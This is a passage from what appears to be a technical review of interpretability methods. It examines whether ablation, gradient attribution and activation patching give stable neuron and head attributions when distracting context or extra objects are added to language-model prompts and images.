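A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For an ablation of the unit feeding the sigmoid, the score is 0.96 on the distracted prompt and 0 on the clean one. The score of 0 understates the error, because the gradient overestimates the clean effect by 31% through higher-order terms that the score omits. Computing the score on both prompts would still reveal the worse case. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute for that of the full network. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two.

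### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose the output is the larger of two units' activations. If only the first unit is active, at 1, ablating it lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the added context also activates the second unit at 1, ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. Single-unit ablation on the distracted prompt would therefore identify neither unit as important, even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

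The direction of patching affects which components it finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run, from denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. When two components are redundant, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. The results are reversed when the output needs both components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, note that most circuit discovery relies on noising and argue that gradient estimates of noising miss redundant connections altogether. They recommend running both directions and comparing the results.

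In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in language models. After they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, which researchers now call self-repair. The first known example comes from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces the recovery after their removal to later heads, some of which copy the name more strongly, while others that normally suppress it suppress it less.

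Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after an ablation.

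Normalisation accounted for part of this repair, making up for about 30% of a head's direct effect by their rough estimate. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls and the remaining contributions grow. In the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), ablating the second unit raises the first from 1.2 to 2.0 after normalisation. If the context adds 12 in the third position, the same ablation raises the first unit only from 0.46 to 0.49. A distractor can therefore change how much of an ablation's effect the network compensates for.

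Another part of the compensation came from neurons that had been cancelling some of the head's contribution and cancelled less once the head was ablated. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. If the compensating neurons vary this much between prompts, single-unit ablation scores will probably vary too.

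Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that components respond to the damage at all. In their account, the compensating units were already opposing the ablated unit in the intact model, and the ablation merely takes away what they were opposing. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two core neurons per model carried 53% to 57% of the total effect. They then varied the core signal by a dose $\lambda$. At +1 a core neuron has its normal activation, at −1 the activation it has on the opposite statement, and at 0 the midpoint. A downstream unit's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

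$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning those directions worked against the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would give a bend instead of a line. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated, although the two figures measure different things. The evidence covers one task at one answer position, and the researchers picked units whose output weights favour words about truth or falsehood. It fits their account well for that task but doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

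Their dose scale also shows a problem with zero ablation when distracting text is added. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 on the true statement goes past the opposite value, to a dose of −2. If an added sentence raises both activations by 2, to 5 and 3, the neuron distinguishes the statements as well as before, but zero ablation is now a dose of −4. The measured effect can change because the intervention got bigger. A fairer replacement is the midpoint of the two activations, or the activation on the opposite statement, measured with the same sentence added.

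### Superposition

The standard account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active only rarely, the networks stored more features than they had units. One solution packed five features into two units, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Overlap causes little error as long as few features are active at once, because a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference.

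An added sentence makes more features active at once, which is the situation this arrangement handles worst. Suppose the first of the two units lies along feature 1. Its activation is

$$a_1=f_1+0.31f_2-0.81f_3-0.81f_4+0.31f_5$$

where each $f$ is the strength of one feature. If feature 1 stands for capital cities, a researcher who looks at clean prompts will see an activation of 1 and call this a capital-city unit. A distractor that activates only feature 2 gives it 0.31, with no capital in sight. A distractor that activates feature 3 alongside feature 1 pulls it down to 0.19. A threshold at 0.31 would remove the first error, but with features 2 and 5 both active the unit reaches 0.62 and passes the threshold.

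Interference of this kind affects every single-unit method. A difference in means cancels it only if the distracting features are equally common with and without the concept. Ablation removes the unit's share of all five features, so on a distracted prompt it damages more than the capital-cities feature. A probe over both units, such as A − B, can subtract some of the interference. The toy networks show that a distractor can cause this interference, but not how often that happens in a large model.

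### Changes in computation and artefacts of the method

We can tell the two apart using the calculations above. For each one, the table compares the exact effect of setting a quantity to zero with the gradient estimate of that effect, before and after the distractor is added.

| Toy case | Raw value | Exact effect of zeroing | Gradient times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: content of the target token (set to 1) | 1 → 1 | 0.88 → 0.40 | 0.88 → 0.40 |
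| Attention: score of the target token | 2 → 2 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.48 |
| Normalisation: first unit | 3 → 3 | 1.20 → 0.46 | 0.77 → 0.44 |
| Saturation: unit feeding the sigmoid | 2 → 2 | 0.38 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.035 |
| Redundancy: first of two units | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → undefined (a tie) |
| Superposition: first unit, feature 3 added | 1 → 0.19 | 1 → 0.19 | 1 → 0.19 |

The exact effect changes in every row, so part of each change comes from the network itself. The gap between the last two columns is the artefact of the gradient method. For the attention score, the gradient gets the direction wrong. Only superposition changes the raw value, so a method based on how strongly the unit responds would show no change in the other five rows. A researcher can run exact ablations on both prompts for the units whose gradient scores moved most. If the exact effects agree across prompts, the method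 caused the change. If they differ, redundancy is still possible, and the researcher can test for it by ablating suspected partners together.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which the computation changed but ablation didn't show where. Liu gave six models eight worked examples, all labelled "cat", then a description of a dog, and at most 12% of their answers were correct. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers still favoured "dog" almost every time, but later layers overrode it. In Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of three attention layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost its level on the balanced prompt. Zeroing the heads that direct logit attribution identified as the source of the error didn't restore "dog". Patching feed-forward blocks recovered very little, so a list of neurons would have left out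 most of what the misleading labels changed.

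## Do neurons in language models keep their roles when context competes?

Most experiments with distracting text have been on attention heads. The best-known evidence about single neurons comes from prompts without distracting text, so it bears only indirectly on whether neurons keep their roles when context competes. The effect of distracting text on models' answers is better documented than its effect on neurons.

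Shi, Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that irrelevant sentences lower language models' accuracy, a loss that Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, have since tried to explain. In current models the effect is easy to miss. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and tested eight models. The average accuracy of gpt-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. Individual questions changed more, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in a model's probability of answering question $i$ correctly, instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

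$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

If the score on one question falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the score on another rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the average change is zero, but the instability, or average absolute change, is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a noise floor estimated by resampling answers to the bare questions. The remaining instability was between 1.4 and 4.9 points for gpt-5.5 and at most 13.6 points for any model. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on one benchmark, while gpt-5.5 never lost more than about 12. The affected questions also differed from model to model. Attribution studies therefore have to measure behaviour prompt by prompt, because an unchanged average is poor evidence that any particular prompt was unaffected.

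Meaningful text can hurt performance more. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, found that giving the model documents without the answer lowered its scores on factual questions by 30–40% compared with giving it no documents. Training on such examples reduced the drop to 10%. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the distractors became more similar to the question, but longer distractors did not lengthen the output.

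Part of the cause is contextual entrainment, in which models give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Niu, Yuan and colleagues found and named this effect in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025). In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu and Chu found the same effect for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models. It was weaker in larger models.

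Entrainment makes the distractor's words likelier, and since probabilities sum to one, that alone makes the right answer less likely. It doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit can fall. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and several sentences placed before it:

| Sentence before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
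| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

In this example, an irrelevant sentence about computers lowers the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as a false claim does. The sentence about France raises it, presumably because it indicates what kind of answer is expected. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) uses sentences like the one about France as distractors, yet in about three quarters of its test cases they reduced the right answer's lead over the distractor's answer. Both results can hold if the sentence raises the logit of "Paris" more than that of "Berlin". Measuring only the right answer's logit would therefore make the sentence about France look helpful.

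### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues claimed that a few feed-forward neurons express each fact. For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose attribution score exceeded a fifth of the highest score. They first required a neuron to recur in 70% of the differently worded prompts for a fact, then adjusted this cutoff until the average was two to five neurons per fact.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for high activation alone had almost no effect.

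These tests varied the wording but added nothing to the prompt. Dai and colleagues came closer to testing a distractor when they collected web texts for each fact and hid the answer wherever it appeared. The fact's neurons had a mean activation of 0.485 in texts about both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, but 0.019 in texts collected for the first part alone. Activation also differed among sentences that named both places. The two neurons for the Dublin fact averaged 6.36 for "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland" but slightly below zero for a sentence that didn't call Dublin the capital.

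So the neurons stayed active among extra words when the sentence expressed the fact. But the sentences differ in many ways, and the check never compares the same question with and without a distractor. It also measures the neurons' activation rather than their effect on the model's output.

### The same neurons for every fact

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to GPT-2 small and reached a very different conclusion. Balogh looked only at the last feed-forward block, where earlier analysis had identified 27 neurons with recognisable general functions. Some push the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "in". Balogh calls them routing neurons because they seem to adjust predictions the attention heads have already assembled.

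On 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to this group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. (The paper reports a ratio of 36.5, but its figures give about 41.) Eight of the routing neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". When Balogh set a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose on 17 prompts, stayed about the same on two and fell on one.

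| | Dai and colleagues | Balogh |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT base | GPT-2 small |
| Feed-forward blocks searched | All 12 | The last |
| Facts or prompts | 27,738 facts | 20 prompts |
| Neurons set to zero | About 4 per fact | 20 per prompt |
| Recurrence across unrelated facts | 0.09 neurons per pair | Eight neurons in at least 16 prompts |
| Probability of the right answer | Fell by 29% of its value | Rose by 8.0 points |

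When a neuron recurs across unrelated facts, this suggests that it has a generic role. For example, if the only candidates for the next word are "Dublin" and "the", each with a logit of 2, and one neuron contributes 1 to the logit of "the", then removing that neuron raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.50 to 0.73. If the neuron has the same effect on "Berlin" in a question about Germany, it strongly influences both answers without storing either fact. Three of Balogh's eight recurring neurons are active on 79% to 88% of all tokens in Wikipedia text, which is consistent with a generic role.

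Comparing wordings, as Dai and colleagues do, wouldn't remove such a neuron, because it recurs in every wording, but contrasting two facts would. If the neuron has the same activation on the Ireland and Italy prompts, replacing one activation with the other changes nothing, so its score is zero.

Generic neurons also inflate measurements of stability. Balogh's eight neurons recur so often that any two of the 20 prompts share between 5 and 7 of them on average. Two random lists of 20 neurons from a pool of 3,072 would share only 0.13 on average. An attribution could therefore keep a quarter or more of its neurons under a distractor even if it retained nothing specific to the fact. The overlap between lists for unrelated facts is a better baseline than chance.

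Balogh's result does not clearly refute the original claim. Zeroing the neuron that promotes "the" makes "Dublin" more likely, so Dai and colleagues' method would give the neuron a negative score, −0.23, and their threshold would exclude it. Zeroing any single neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability, but zeroing the neurons on Balogh's list together raised it. The list may have been ranked by absolute score, or the neurons may interact. The paper doesn't state how negative scores were treated or describe a step for comparing wordings.

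The models also perform different tasks. BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. GPT-2 continues an open sentence, and "The capital of France is" can continue with "the" or "a". In a separate set of Balogh's prompts, "Paris" ranked only fifth among GPT-2's predictions. Neurons that promote function words can therefore lower the right answer's probability more in GPT-2 than in a typical fill-in-the-blank question for BERT.

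Twenty prompts are enough to show that the rise wasn't due to one or two unusual facts. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of prompts with a rise would be about 64% to 95%. But the prompts all test much the same neurons in one block of one small, early model. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

### When context changes what a neuron is good for

Balogh's other measurements show that the usefulness of the same neurons can depend on context. Seven of the 27 neurons are active on most ordinary text, and Balogh counted how many of them were active at each token. The last feed-forward block raised the probability of the actual next token by 18.7 points on average when none of the seven were active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all of them were. These neurons tend to be active where the next word is easy to predict, so the block helps most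 where the rest of the model is least certain.

Ablating a group of five neurons that promote function words produces a smaller reversal. It raised perplexity by 2.4% where few of the seven were active and lowered it by 0.4% where most were. The five neurons' output weights are the same in both cases, so they kept their role if "role" means what a neuron adds to the residual stream, but not if it means whether the neuron helps the prediction. Balogh compared different tokens in Wikipedia text, so it remains open how much adding a distractor to a fixed question would change how many of the seven are active.

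Neurons can also have more than one range of activation. Neuron 2123 in the same block has many activations near 0.3 and a smaller cluster above 1.5. It counts as active on 70.9% of tokens with a cutoff of 0.1, but on only 11.3% with a cutoff of 1.0, which separates the two clusters. If an added sentence raised its activation from 0.3 to 1.5, the neuron would count as active both before and after under the lower cutoff. A difference in means would show the increase of 1.2, but not that the neuron had moved from one cluster to the other.

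If a neuron activates at around 0.3 for one concept and around 1.5 for another, a distractor that adds 1.2 would make an example of the first concept look like an example of the second. The neuron adds the same output vector in both cases, scaled five times larger for the second, so only later nonlinear steps can treat the two activation levels differently. For neuron 2123, the change would hardly affect the prediction. Setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so its activation indicates the model's state but does little to cause it.

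A neuron can keep its role even when its activation changes. If its role is to track the surrounding text, like the neuron Gibson found for Commonwealth and American English, it is still performing that role when a distractor changes its activation.

Kukreja and colleagues come closest to testing feed-forward computation directly. They compared the same question with and without an irrelevant prefix in five models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL. They measured how strongly the feed-forward output at the position of the subject, such as "Germany", favoured words associated with that subject over words associated with another. The prefix left this signal effectively unchanged. The feed-forward blocks also added associations at the prefix's words, so information about computers appeared alongside the information about Germany.

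This is good evidence that irrelevant text does not erase what the feed-forward blocks add about the subject. It is weaker evidence about individual neurons, because the measurement sums over a whole block, so some neurons could lose influence while others compensate. The measurement is also at the subject's position, whereas Dai and colleagues score neurons at the blank. The sentence about computers also doesn't suggest a competing answer, unlike the example in which the cousin says Cork.

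### Heads that carry the distractor's influence

A distractor can reach the answer position only through attention heads, which makes them the natural place to look for its influence. Zheng and Shi studied prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" competes with "Beijing". They covered 19 kinds of relation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure is the margin $M$, the logit of the right answer minus that of the distractor's answer. If $S$ is a set of heads and $M_S$ the margin after zeroing them, the recovery is

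$$R_S=\frac{M_S(\text{distracted})-M(\text{distracted})}{M(\text{clean})-M(\text{distracted})}$$

A value of 1 means zeroing the heads restored all of the lost margin. Zheng and Shi counted only prompts where the model preferred the right answer without the distractor and lost at least 0.5 of its margin when the distractor was added, so their figures cover only cases where the distractor worked.

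Zheng and Shi gave each head a switch and trained the switches to increase the margin on distracted prompts, then zeroed the 80 highest-ranked heads out of 1,024. Recovery was 1.46 when they searched on a mixture of relations and 1.40 when they searched on each relation separately. The mixed list shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation list, against about 6 expected by chance. Heads that rarely appeared in the single-relation searches gave a recovery of only 0.08. *Llama See, Llama Do* had described entrainment heads as largely task-specific. Zheng and Shi argue instead for a shared core, with smaller groups of heads that matter more for particular relations. The overlap figures support their view, and searches on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave the same pattern.

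A recovery of 1.46 also means that zeroing did more than undo the distraction, since the margin ended up larger than on the clean prompt. In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs on the clean prompt, and recovery was 0.60. The tests also differ in which positions they changed, since zeroing affected every position and replacement only the last. The replacement figure is still the better estimate of how much of the distractor's influence these heads carry to the answer position.

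Some heads that responded to distractors also contributed to correct answers when there were none. On other prompts without distractors, the right answer was among the model's top three choices 82.9% of the time. Zeroing the heads on the mixed list barely changed this (84.1%), but zeroing the heads from the search on capitals reduced it to 72.3%. The same head may therefore carry the distractor on distracted prompts and help recall facts on clean ones.

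Irrelevant text seems to work partly by drawing attention away from the question. Kukreja and colleagues scored each head $h$ by its attention to the prefix, $a_h$, multiplied by the loss in its direct contribution to the right answer, $L_h$, averaged over examples:

$$s_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_h^{(i)}\,\max\!\left(0,\;L_h^{(i)}(\text{clean})-L_h^{(i)}(\text{distracted})\right)$$

The high-scoring heads shifted attention from the question to the prefix. They added support for the prefix's words, but the right answer lost support mainly because they contributed less from the question, as expected from attention dilution. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the prefix recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four other tasks. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads using only factual recall, so the result isn't limited to the prompts used to find them.

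Examples in a prompt can also conflict with each other. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked four Qwen and Llama models to infer a rule from worked examples, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. When one example followed a different rule, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. When Qwen3 4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, it applied the conflicting example's rule 81% of the time.

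Jiao and colleagues looked for two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", which tend to lie in early and middle layers, attend strongly to one example and change their output a lot when that example is wrong. "Susceptible heads", which lie mostly in late layers, are those whose direct contribution shifts furthest from the right rule towards the wrong one. In Llama 3.2 3B, disabling eight vulnerability heads raised accuracy 11.1% above its value with the wrong example, while disabling eight random heads lowered it by about 2%. But disabling five vulnerability heads had no effect, and in Qwen3 4B no choice of heads gained more than 2%. A small group of heads clearly matters in some models, but the ranking does not reliably find it.

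The late heads were more consistent across tasks. In Qwen3 4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads appeared in both the arithmetic task and a task with invented words, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. The model has more than a thousand heads, so fewer than one shared head would be expected by chance.

Eight examples labeled "cat" led Liu's models to call a dog a cat. These examples count as competing context only if the task is to classify the animal, but eight identical labels are also fair evidence that the task is to answer "cat" every time. Liu's further tests make this second interpretation less likely. When the labels were five different nonsense words, four models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". One correct example placed just before the question completely reversed the error, while the same example placed at the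 start had no effect.

| Study | Added text | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kukreja and colleagues | Unrelated sentence or paragraph | Block about 10 heads from reading it | 57% of lost accuracy recovered |
| Zheng and Shi | True fact about something else | Zero 80 heads | 146% of lost margin recovered |
| Zheng and Shi | True fact about something else | Give 80 heads their clean outputs at the answer | 60% of lost margin recovered |
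| Jiao and colleagues | One wrong worked example | Disable 5 to 10 selected heads | Accuracy up by 0 to 11% |
| Liu | Eight examples with one label | Give 4 heads their outputs from balanced examples | 88% of lost probability recovered |

Kukreja and colleagues estimate that about 1% of heads matter, Liu and Chu 2–4%, and Zheng and Shi 8%. Zheng and Shi set their number in advance after trying four sizes, so the differences partly reflect how many heads each team chose to modify.

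### Why two methods can pick different heads

Direct logit attribution counts only what a head itself adds to the logits, whereas activation patching also includes effects that pass through later components.

Suppose an early head marks "cat" as the label to copy, in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits. Two later heads read the mark, and each adds 1 to the logit of "cat". Direct logit attribution gives the early head 0 and the later heads 1 each. Patching the early head removes the mark and lowers the logit by 2, while patching either later head lowers it by 1. The two methods rank the heads in opposite order. Both are correct, because direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, while patching also includes its effect through later heads.

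In Pythia-1B, Liu found that direct logit attribution and patching both ranked head 5 in layer 10 first, although patching that head alone recovered only 16.7% of the lost probability. Direct logit attribution ranked head 2 in layer 11 second, but that head was not among the top eight by patching. The next three heads by patching were in layers 7, 8 and 10. When Liu patched whole attention layers in groups of three, each of the ten best groups included layer 7. This fits the example above, in which early heads act through later ones, although Liu did not trace those connections.

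Zeroing the heads picked by direct logit attribution failed to restore "dog" and made the model worse on balanced examples. Patching can succeed where zeroing fails because zeroing only removes support for the wrong answer, whereas patching can also add support for the right one. Suppose "cat" leads by 3, and two heads contribute 0.8 each to that lead. Zeroing them leaves "cat" ahead by 1.4. If the same heads favour "dog" by 0.8 each on balanced examples, patching in those outputs puts "dog" ahead by 0.2. Success with patching therefore doesn't prove that these heads caused the error.

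Kukreja and colleagues found a similar contrast within one set of heads. When they blocked all the middle-layer heads from reading the prefix at the answer position, the right answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. But restoring the outputs these heads had produced without the prefix recovered 41% to 90% of the loss. Most of the distractor's influence on these heads must therefore have reached them indirectly, through earlier changes to other positions or to the answer position itself. Testing only the direct route would have made the heads seem unimportant.

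Kukreja and colleagues compute direct logit attribution from each head's raw output and leave out the final normalisation. Adding distracting text can change the divisor used in that normalisation, so their score can misjudge how much of a head's direct support reaches the logits. They describe the score as a measure of alignment rather than a causal effect, and their blocking experiment is stronger evidence.

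### Added text in the indirect object task

Kukreja and colleagues also used the indirect object task. In one prompt, "Springs compress under load" comes before a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. The answer depends on who did what, not on a stored fact. The researchers found no feed-forward signal at the names like the one at "Germany", but associations still appeared at the words about springs. Feed-forward blocks can preserve facts about a subject, but they have no obvious similar role in this task, so a list of neurons from factual recall is a poor guide to it.

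The sentence about springs contains no names, so "John" is still the only name that appears twice. The known circuit for this task includes heads that detect a repeated name, and the correct answer is the other name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had slept badly" would be a harder test because both names would then appear twice, although any reader would still answer "Mary". If a model also answered "Mary", the circuit might be using more than repetition, or other heads might be producing the answer instead. Ablating the original heads on the longer prompt would help separate these explanations, because a large drop in the margin would show that the model still depends on them.

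## What happens in image networks when other objects are in view?

A second object in a photograph can change a unit's activation without covering any part of the first object. If a bicycle stands next to a dog, for example, a channel's average over the whole image includes the positions the bicycle occupies. Experiments that add objects mostly measure whether the network still recognises the target, while experiments on single units mostly use ordinary photographs. Neither directly measures how an added object changes a unit's attribution. The most explicit theory of such changes concerns regions of the image rather than units.

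### How a unit responds to two objects

In many areas of the visual cortex, a neuron's response to two objects is close to a weighted average of its responses to each one alone. Orhan and Ma (2018), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, call this stimulus mixing and write it as

$$f_k(s_1,s_2)=w_1 f_k(s_1)+w_2 f_k(s_2)$$

where $f_k$ is the mean response of neuron $k$. If the neuron's response is 10 to a dog and 2 to a bicycle, and both weights are 0.5, its response to the pair is 6. A fox on its own might also produce 6, so the response no longer shows whether a dog is present.

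Reading two neurons together can separate the objects, but the noise grows. The simplest model in Orhan and Ma has two noisy neurons and two quantities to recover, $s_1$ and $s_2$, one for each object. The first neuron's response, $r_1$, gives weight $w$ to $s_1$ and the remaining weight, $1-w$, to $s_2$. The second neuron's response, $r_2$, has the same two weights in reverse. With $w=1$, the first neuron depends only on the first object. With more mixing, the estimate of $s_1$ has to subtract part of the second response:

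$$\hat{s}_1=\frac{w\,r_1-(1-w)\,r_2}{2w-1}$$

Dividing by $2w-1$ magnifies the noise. If the noise in the two neurons is independent and equally large, the variance of the estimate is 1.9 times its value without mixing at $w=0.8$ and 13 times at $w=0.6$. At $w=0.5$ both neurons carry the same average, and no decoder can separate the objects. Shared noise increases the variance less because the subtraction removes much of it. With a noise correlation of 0.9, the factor at $w=0.6$ falls from 13 to 2.2.

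Orhan and Ma found the same pattern in simulations with thousands of neurons. Going from no mixing to equal weights harmed decoding more than halving the neurons' responses or doubling their noise variance did. The harm was worst when the two objects were similar, and it tended to grow with the number of objects. It was smaller when the weights varied across neurons.

Neurons can mix signals from two objects without losing information about either one. Suppose one neuron computes $s_1+s_2$ and another computes $s_1-s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the signals from the first and second objects. Each neuron is equally sensitive to both objects, so a single-unit analysis would not identify either neuron as a detector of the first object. But a probe over both neurons can recover $s_1$ by taking half the sum of their responses, with no more noise than if the signals had not been mixed.

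This theory describes cortical neurons, and image networks may combine objects differently. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring activations with their mean, is close to the weighted average in the formula. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, and Orhan and Ma found that neurons lose less information when their response follows the stronger stimulus.

### Units described as object detectors

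In 2015, Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues tested a version of this criterion in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They used AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and the 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector of monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 images showed monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the set, and 72 of the 1,241 didn't activate the unit at all.

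Gale and colleagues also found the threshold at which each unit best separated one class from the rest. Each unit's score was the share of that class's images above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it. The best unit, again for monarchs, scored 0.91 out of 1, but they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold did not show monarchs.

The rarity of monarchs, which make up only 0.17% of the photographs, largely explains the apparent conflict between these two figures. A score of 0.91 allows up to 9% of the other images above the threshold, or about 65,000 images, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs. By this arithmetic, false alarms can make up at most about 98% of the images above the threshold, slightly less than the reported figure. The unit's activation is informative about monarchs even though most images above the threshold show something else.

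Gale and colleagues added no distractors. A second object could make the problem worse, because it can lower a unit's activation from the top of its range, where nearly all images show monarch butterflies, to the middle, where few do.

Gale and colleagues got similar results for three units in newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that earlier researchers had ranked as the best bus detectors. None of the three met the 75% criterion. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks, but only when the networks had to remember several words at once. Gale and colleagues suggest that image classifiers don't develop such units because they have to name only one object at a time, but acknowledge that network size could also explain the difference.

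### Crowding and pasted objects

People sometimes fail to recognise an object when other objects are close to it, even though nothing covers it and they would recognise it alone. Psychologists call this crowding and the nearby objects flankers. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) looked for the same effect in small convolutional networks. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten even digits, then placed other characters beside the digits.

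Accuracy fell as flankers became more numerous and moved closer to the target, which Volokitin and colleagues attribute mainly to pooling. Letters in decorative typefaces did the most harm, followed by odd digits and then handwritten characters from other alphabets. Similarity to the target could explain why odd digits did more harm than the handwritten characters, but not why the letters did the most, since they look less like handwritten digits. The letters contain about twice as many white pixels and many more edges, so they probably activate more of the network's filters.

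Training with flankers helped only under familiar conditions. Networks trained with flankers 120 pixels from the digit recognised digits better with such flankers than without any. When the flankers were 240 pixels away, the networks were less accurate than on isolated digits. A test of stability should therefore vary an added object's position as well as its identity. The network's design also mattered. A network that processed the centre of the image at higher resolution could recognise digits near the centre among flankers, even though it had trained only on isolated digits.

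These experiments measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether the flankers changed activations in the hidden layers or whether the final layer misclassified activations that still contained the answer. Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, looked inside the network and separated two ways an object can distract. They pasted a smaller picture at the edge of each of 1,150 photographs, covering a tenth of the area. A salient distractor changed which parts of the image stood out in colour, brightness or orientation. A semantic distractor came from a photograph whose captions had a very different meaning. They also used some distractors with both properties and some with neither. Those with neither control for the pasting itself, much as a neutral sentence of matched length does for text.

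For each layer, Opiełka and colleagues recorded how much the network's activations differed between every pair of photographs. They correlated this matrix, $D$, with a reference matrix of how much the original photographs differed in saliency or in caption meaning. The disturbance was the change in that correlation:

$$\Delta=\left|\rho(D_{\text{distracted}},D_{\text{ref}})-\rho(D_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{ref}})\right|$$

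One study compared ResNets, which are convolutional, with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a language model processes tokens. Among networks trained to label objects, salient distractors disturbed the ResNets more than the vision transformers. CLIP training, which teaches a network to match images with captions, reduced this disturbance in ResNets but made vision transformers more sensitive to semantic distractors. Semantic distractors also harmed classification more than salient ones did.

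This measure can't show whether single units kept their roles. If the distractors made two channels swap roles in every photograph, the differences between photographs would stay the same and $\Delta$ would be zero, but any attribution to either channel would be wrong.

Opiełka and colleagues also examined heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to show which parts of an image support the answer. The heatmaps often highlighted the salient distractor even though the networks still classified the image correctly, probably because the pasted picture was similar in meaning to the original.

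### Selectivity and causal importance

Researchers often assume that a highly selective unit must matter to the network. A common measure of selectivity compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean for the others:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{others}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{others}}}$$

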